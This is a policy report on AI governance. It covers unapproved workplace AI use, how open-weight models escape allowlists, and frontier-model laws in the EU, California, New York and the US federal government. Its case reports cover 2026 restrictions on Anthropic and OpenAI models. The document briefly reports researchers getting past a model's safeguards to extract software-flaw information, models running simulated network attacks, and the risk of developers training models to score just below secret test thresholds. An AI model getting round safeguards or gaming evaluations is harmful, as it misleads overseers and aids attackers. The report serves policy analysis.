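The rules do stop some people in KPMG's survey. Of the employees who never use AI at work, 14 percent gave a lack of approval or permission as a reason. That is about 4 percent of all employees, and it doesn't count people who use AI less often because of the rules. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), based on an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, also found that employer restrictions often held people back from using ChatGPT.

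Others hide their use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI. Three participants used it anyway, but only on their own laptops, so company logs would not have recorded any violations. One, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to those employees' use. People who rely on AI to keep up with sighted colleagues have an unusually strong reason to ignore a ban, so other programmers may be more likely to comply.

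Bans probably stop casual users and push some of the keenest onto devices the employer can't see, so it can't notice when they upload something sensitive. Outright bans had become rare by late 2024 in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. About 6 percent of workers reported one, compared with 43 percent whose employer encouraged use.

Many employers couldn't tell whether their rules worked. In a 2026 study of data breach costs, 68 percent of organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect unapproved use, up from 63 percent a year earlier, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

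### Banks and other supervised workplaces

Staff ought to follow allowlists more closely at banks, law firms and hospitals, which handle confidential data and answer to outside regulators, and where staff can lose a professional licence as well as a job. Humlum and Vestergaard found that bans persisted in some of these fields, including among financial advisers, who handle sensitive data, and legal professionals, who need accurate facts.

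The evidence that staff obey company allowlists is thin. The Italian financial analysts described earlier used less AI during the ChatGPT ban, but OpenAI itself was enforcing it, so the case doesn't show that a bank's own list would have worked. Government offices also have strict rules, yet *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals said they used unapproved AI. That is lower than most survey figures for workers in general, though differences in wording could explain the gap.

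*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, by contrast, cites Australian evidence of higher risk in regulated sectors. Higher risk doesn't necessarily mean more rule-breaking, because the same careless upload does more damage at a hospital than at a furniture shop. The paper also describes unapproved AI apps that stay in use inside organisations for long periods.

Banks have had the same trouble with messaging apps. US regulators have fined dozens of financial firms since 2021 because staff, including some senior managers, discussed business on personal phones in apps the firms weren't recording. Those employees knew that regulators required records of their messages. A bank can keep an unapproved chatbot off its own computers but will find it much harder to stop an adviser from describing a client's problem to one on a phone.

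## Measurements of open-weight models: what lists cannot see

Bank staff can use personal ChatGPT accounts only as long as OpenAI keeps them open. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no account to close, and nobody else sees the requests. Researchers therefore have to estimate use from downloads, traffic through commercial services and scans of the internet. These measures are all partial, but they suggest that open-weight models are now very widely used, and that much of this use still depends on companies that could refuse it.

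### Why a published model escapes a list

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never again ban that model's users, improve its safeguards or recall the copies, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Programmers can also train a copied model further, merge it with another or compress it to run on a smaller computer, then upload the result under a new name. An official could try to recognise the files by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that other people had repackaged each modified model in its sample 2.4 times on average, so copies survived even if the original disappeared.

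Private use is the hardest to control. A model running on a laptop doesn't need to send prompts anywhere, so a network filter has nothing to block. Heavier penalties won't help much because the share of private use that checkers recognise and stop (c in the formula from the theory section) is close to zero.

### Where someone can still refuse

Few people do everything themselves, though. Most download their models from a well-known site, and many pay another company to run them.

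Hugging Face is the main site for downloading open-weight models. If it took a model down, many casual users would probably not look for it elsewhere. But other sites carry the same files, including ModelScope in China and the library of Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. For a removal to work, all of these sites would have to take the model down before copies spread.

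Cloud hosts have more control over the largest models, because few people own hardware that can run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes about 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take more than 40 cards. Most users therefore rent access from a company that runs the model. A government that ordered the main hosts to drop a model would affect many people.

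A customer can also rent a bare server and load the weights onto it, and the host may never learn which model is running. The identity checks proposed for cloud customers wouldn't help much, because they are designed to detect very large training runs.

The hardware barrier also weakens with time. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

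Controls could also target the companies that build open-weight models into their products. Some well-known Western products run on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service assistant. In March 2026 the makers of Cursor, an American coding tool, confirmed a user's discovery that their new model, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A government could easily find either company, and both would probably obey a ban. But before that discovery, a buyer with Moonshot on its exclusion list would have had no obvious reason to reject Cursor.

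### What downloads count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the site had recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. The Chinese total had been 97 million a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million.

Qwen is also the usual starting point for people who adapt models. Its share of new derivatives (modified versions that others upload) rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. A list that barred Qwen and everything built on it would therefore have covered more than two-thirds of the adapted models then being uploaded to the site. Lambert and Brand found these derivatives through a tag that names the parent model. A list-keeper could use the same tag, but someone trying to avoid a ban could leave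 it out.

None of these figures is a count of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if nobody reads the model's answers, but a cloud host may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, and describes the public counts as less precise.

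Automated downloads probably favour small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still follow the same trends as other measures of use. That seems right for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but downloads can be badly misleading about a single developer. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Llama's recorded share of open-model traffic had fallen to zero by August 2025, though the data cover only the ten most-used open models each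 month, so some use may remain. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that had 27 percent of that traffic by January, without a comparable rise in downloads.

### Traffic, exposed servers and research papers

OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use because they count the tokens that models process. A study described in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* found that hosted models such as GPT-5 had about 70 percent of the traffic in 2025. By mid-2026 the shares had almost reversed, and open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the traffic that Tunguz could classify. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese.

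The phrase "global usage" in ARY News' headline is too broad. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who want to compare models and prices, and open-weight models are often much cheaper. Its figures exclude use through the ChatGPT and Gemini apps and by companies that buy directly from a model's developer. The open-weight share of all AI use is almost certainly well below 69 percent.

A list-keeper can also restrict OpenRouter's traffic, because each request passes through OpenRouter and a company that runs the model, and either can refuse it. These figures therefore measure how popular open-weight models are with one group of developers, not how much use escapes control.

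A scan of the internet comes closer to measuring that. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama without the monitoring and access controls of a commercial service. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reported that most of the activity over 293 days came from about 23,000 of all the computers found, or 13 percent.

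The scan could find only machines that anyone can reach over the internet. It would miss ordinary laptops, servers behind company firewalls, and machines running a different program, so the true number of self-hosted models is probably far higher. We also don't know how many people use each of the 175,108 machines it found, and some may hardly ever be used.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers used in papers about language models. Of the papers that used a single model family, 22 percent used Qwen. That was about half of the open-weight choices, so roughly 44 percent of these papers used open-weight models. The share is likely to be lower among ordinary businesses, because researchers often need the weights to study how a model works.

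Mozilla's developer survey also suggests that a lot of use is experimental. Seventy-nine percent of the developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products or services less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Because Mozilla campaigns for open AI, this finding is more persuasive than the one that more developers use open models.

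### How governments treat open models

China requires whoever runs a model for the public to file it. A firm that offers the public its own copy of DeepSeek's model needs a full filing, even though DeepSeek has already filed its own service. A firm that changes a model's weights also needs a full filing, according to Sabio's guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, which comes from a company that sells help with filings.

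This rule handles renamed models quite well, because officials can test the copy the public will use, whatever the firm calls it. It may also explain why China's list has more filings than registrations, even though few companies train a large model from scratch.

The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI abuses also covered open models. In June the CAC opened a channel for public complaints, and one of its 14 categories was "inadequate security management of open source models", according to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"*. The notice doesn't define the phrase, which could mean a sharing site that hosts unsafe models, a firm that runs a model carelessly, or both.

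China's draft export rules reflect the fact that nobody can recall a published model. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

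The draft could still matter a great deal for future models. If developers needed even a simplified licence before publishing new weights, officials could refuse it before anyone had downloaded them, which is the only time a refusal would affect everyone. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so a refusal by Chinese officials might limit what an American start-up can download more than any American list does. But the Chinese government has said that most AI technology will remain free to export, and it may never block new weights this way.

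The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the original developer, but exempts developers of open models from some of them. A developer that publishes the weights and other key information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does.

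Many strong open-weight models fall below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates, published in May 2026, are 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. All three are far below the 10²⁶ operations that McKernon and colleagues suggested for a national registry. Kimi K3 is much larger and may well be above the EU's threshold.

The EU and China also treat modified models differently. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any derivatives on Hugging Face would come close to that threshold. In China, a much smaller change to the weights can require a full filing, but only if the company offers the modified model to the public.

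The United States has done less about open models. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not appear to cover open ones.

### How long a list of hosted models can matter

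A government can restrict a hosted model from the day of its release. But if an open-weight model with the same abilities is released later, people who were denied the hosted model can use the open-weight one instead. The restriction can therefore keep those abilities scarce for at most the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding the first day that a publicly available hosted model reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

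Other estimates of the lag are longer. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with earlier hosted models. Two later studies looked only at hacking and other cyber skills: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

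| Estimate | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
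| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

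The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because no better open-weight model had come out. Nor has the lag followed a steady trend. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. AISI found that the gap on cyber skills, which was between six and ten months during most of 2025, had since narrowed.

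A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if hosted models have just improved sharply. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the days between its launch as a hosted service and the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. By November, anyone could download its successor, which AISI found comparable to one of Anthropic's strongest models from June.

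These comparisons use models that at least some outsiders can test. Developers may have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is probably longer than measured.

On current evidence, a list that covers only hosted models can keep a given ability scarce for about three to eight months, though someone limited to a home graphics card may have to wait up to a year. Any time officials spend setting up the list comes out of that period. The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, and long before it finished, GLM-5.2 had matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model when the ban began. This didn't defeat the ban, which was meant to get rid of a supplier, but it would have defeated one meant to keep those skills out of circulation.

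AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. A few months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but the repairs also have to reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

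## Legal texts: what registers of frontier models empower governments to do

A head start of a few months is useful to a government only if officials learn about a powerful model early and have the legal authority to hold it back. Most current rules on frontier models give officials information but not that authority. A developer with a duty to notify must tell the government about a model but can release it without waiting for an answer, whereas a developer that needs a licence must wait for a decision, and officials can refuse.

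The table compares the EU's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since June 2026 |
| What a developer must do | Notify the European Commission of each model | Publish safety plans and model reports; report incidents | The same, and file a statement with a state office | Nothing, as taking part is voluntary |
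| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Classified test of cyber abilities |
| List | Public list of models required | None | Developers' statements, held by the state | No public list |
| Power to stop a release over safety | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None | None |
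| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Covered | Covered | Apparently not reviewed |
| Use inside the developer's company | Mostly not covered | Developers report on risks | Developers report on risks | Not restricted |

A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross a threshold based on computing power, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Several strong open-weight models fall below both the EU's threshold and the American states'. The executive order's test measures a dangerous ability directly, but it covers only hacking and related skills, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens could fall outside it.

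### The EU's list and the powers behind it

Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU's threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about a model before its release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission can also designate a model as posing a "systemic risk" on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. This power lets the Commission cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

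The developer doesn't need a reply before putting its model on sale. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Otherwise it has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. If the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though the Commission may protect trade secrets. The EU AI Act sets no date for the first version, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. An early version might be incomplete, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

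Even a complete list would not be an allowlist, because the Act doesn't require a bank or a hospital to check the list before using a model. Hadfield and colleagues proposed such a requirement for a national registry. Under the Act, a careful buyer might ask questions about a missing entry, but could still use the model.

The power to stop a model comes from other parts of the Act. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it considers it necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide sales, the maximum would be €600 million, enough to affect decisions about most products.

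The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The four months since then are too few to show how readily it will use them. A developer might also give in during private talks, and outsiders would then see a delayed or altered product without knowing why.

The recall power is much stronger for hosted models. OpenAI could withdraw a model from Europe the same day the Commission asked, whereas Moonshot could not recall the published weights of Kimi K3.

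The EU's rules also largely leave out models that stay inside the developer's company, because most of the duties apply only to models on the EU market. A developer could use its most capable model for months to write software or do research before it had to answer to the Commission for the risks. China's filing system has the same gap.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report on their models but doesn't create a register of them. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally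 every three months.

These duties could constrain a release indirectly. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if it promises to hold back any model that crosses a certain danger level and then releases one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the promise and can make it vague, and it can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. The penalty is also small for a company that expects to earn billions from the model.

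New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both definitions require a single incident. The thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold.

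New York's legislature went much further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as a Carnegie Endowment article explained the following month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendments removed the ban on releasing such models. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

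What remains of the law is closer to a register than California's law is. Large developers must file an identifying statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The fine is probably too small to force a determined company to file, though most large companies would file anyway to avoid an argument with a regulator.

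New York's new office may matter more than the filing, because it can write detailed rules and will collect reports of serious incidents from developers and the public. Each report must disclose whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance reference publisher IRMI. Officials could therefore learn about an accident with an unreleased model unknown outside the company, but they would need another law to make the company stop using it.

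Illinois has since enacted a similar law. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up and that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency. This is a good argument against writing today's safety tests into a statute. It's less persuasive against giving officials the power to stop a model in an emergency, which wouldn't require fixing any tests in advance.

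Support for licensing used to be stronger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023. It finds that governments have since been converging on published safety frameworks, which leave developers to decide whether to release their models.

### Executive Order 14409

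Trump's order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and a voluntary programme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, according to the text of the order in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The public might get the model much later. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed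 90 days of government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. If officials found something alarming on day 29, the order would give them no power to make the developer wait until day 31. They could only try to persuade the developer or use a different law.

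Secrecy also limits who can act on a designation. Cloud hosts and purchasing offices can't refuse a covered model if they don't know which models are covered, so the designation mainly informs the government and the developer. Linklaters warns its clients in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that a developer may not know where the threshold lies until the NSA has decided. There are still good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published test could help an attacker choose a model or help a developer train one to score just below the threshold.

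The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the White House was asking companies to look at it. The White House did not publish the finished framework, so outsiders can't check what companies agree to do or what happens if a review goes badly.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Officials call the programme voluntary, and under the order's wording, a developer that skipped the review would not violate the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the programme as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

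Others think it amounts to licensing in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a proposed law requiring government approval for advanced models as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

The disagreement is mostly about what happens to a company that refuses a review. The government can cancel its contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's, and can use laws written for other purposes. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models (Office of Congressman Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). A company that has seen this happen to a rival has a strong reason to accept a review, even if it is voluntary under the order.

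Both descriptions are partly right. The order doesn't create a licence, but it gives officials early knowledge of a model, and other laws give them ways to put pressure on its developer. This arrangement is less predictable than a licensing law, because a company under informal pressure may not get the written reasons and right to appeal that normally come with the denial of a licence. It also leaves officials in a weaker position, because a court might rule that an export or purchasing law doesn't authorise that pressure.

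The White House has also asked companies for broader promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment is nonbinding, and each company hires its own auditor. An auditor's warning could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but it wouldn't give the government any new power to require a delay.

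### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
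| Approval needed before every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government safety standards |
| Who checks the models or the developer's safeguards | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes both a register and a power to stop models, with little connection between them. Trahan introduced it with Republican Jay Obernolte and four co-sponsors, and *Congress moves at tech pace* described its list as the first federal public registry of frontier developers. The list would name companies rather than models, so a buyer who checked it would learn only that a model's developer had registered.

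A separate section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after finding that the danger still existed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

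The Secretary could suspend models from companies that are not in the registry. A company would have to register only if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not have to register. The Secretary could still suspend its model, but she would have to learn about it from a source other than the registry.

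The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the regulator raise the bill's 10²⁶ computing threshold but not lower it. McKernon and colleagues expected regulators to lower their threshold as training became more efficient. Raising the threshold would spare more companies from paperwork as large training runs become common, but it would also exempt more capable models from the rules.

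Another clause would have reduced the government's powers by making these emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have stretched an export law to deal with such a risk. The clause would have given developers a clear procedure but left the government less room to improvise if that procedure proved too slow.

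The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. This provision was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which had a similar override. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals.

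Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create full licensing. Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model, so the government would no longer need to prove that a model was about to cause a disaster. Licensing would make anticipatory compliance much more likely, since a developer that expected a refusal would probably change the model or never apply. It would also delay harmless models if the regulator had too few staff.

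The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on use inside companies. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before its release. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

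All three would work better on hosted models than on open-weight ones. The July FRONTIER bill listed releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that might require a new risk assessment, and the Secretary could in principle have stopped a release beforehand. But neither an emergency order nor a licence requirement would be easy to enforce against a Chinese developer with no staff or servers in the United States.

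Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but so far Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three current versions. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current lag of three to eight months, open-weight developers would match today's best hosted models well before then. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders, so that power is the part of the bill most likely to affect the next generation of models.

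## Case reports: government action on named frontier models in 2026

The US government has restricted access to frontier models without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export rule to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. All of these models were hosted, so the government was acting in the conditions where an approved-model list works best.

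### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had started that programme in April to let selected organisations use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to defend their own and open-source software.

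Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered the company's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American users could lawfully have kept Fable 5. However, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed on sale.

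That evening the programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down, so either the 90 minutes began some time after the order arrived or Anthropic missed the deadline.

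On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

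OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 also began on 26 June. About 20 customers got access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). An OpenAI announcement quoted by Willison (2026) suggests that people on ordinary paid plans were using the model by 12 July.

| Who could use it | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
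| 9–12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| July | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Ordinary paid users, by 12 July |

### Two accounts of the danger

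The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. Amazon's chief executive personally warned the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, so it had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

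Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). The government did not publish that evaluation with the order.

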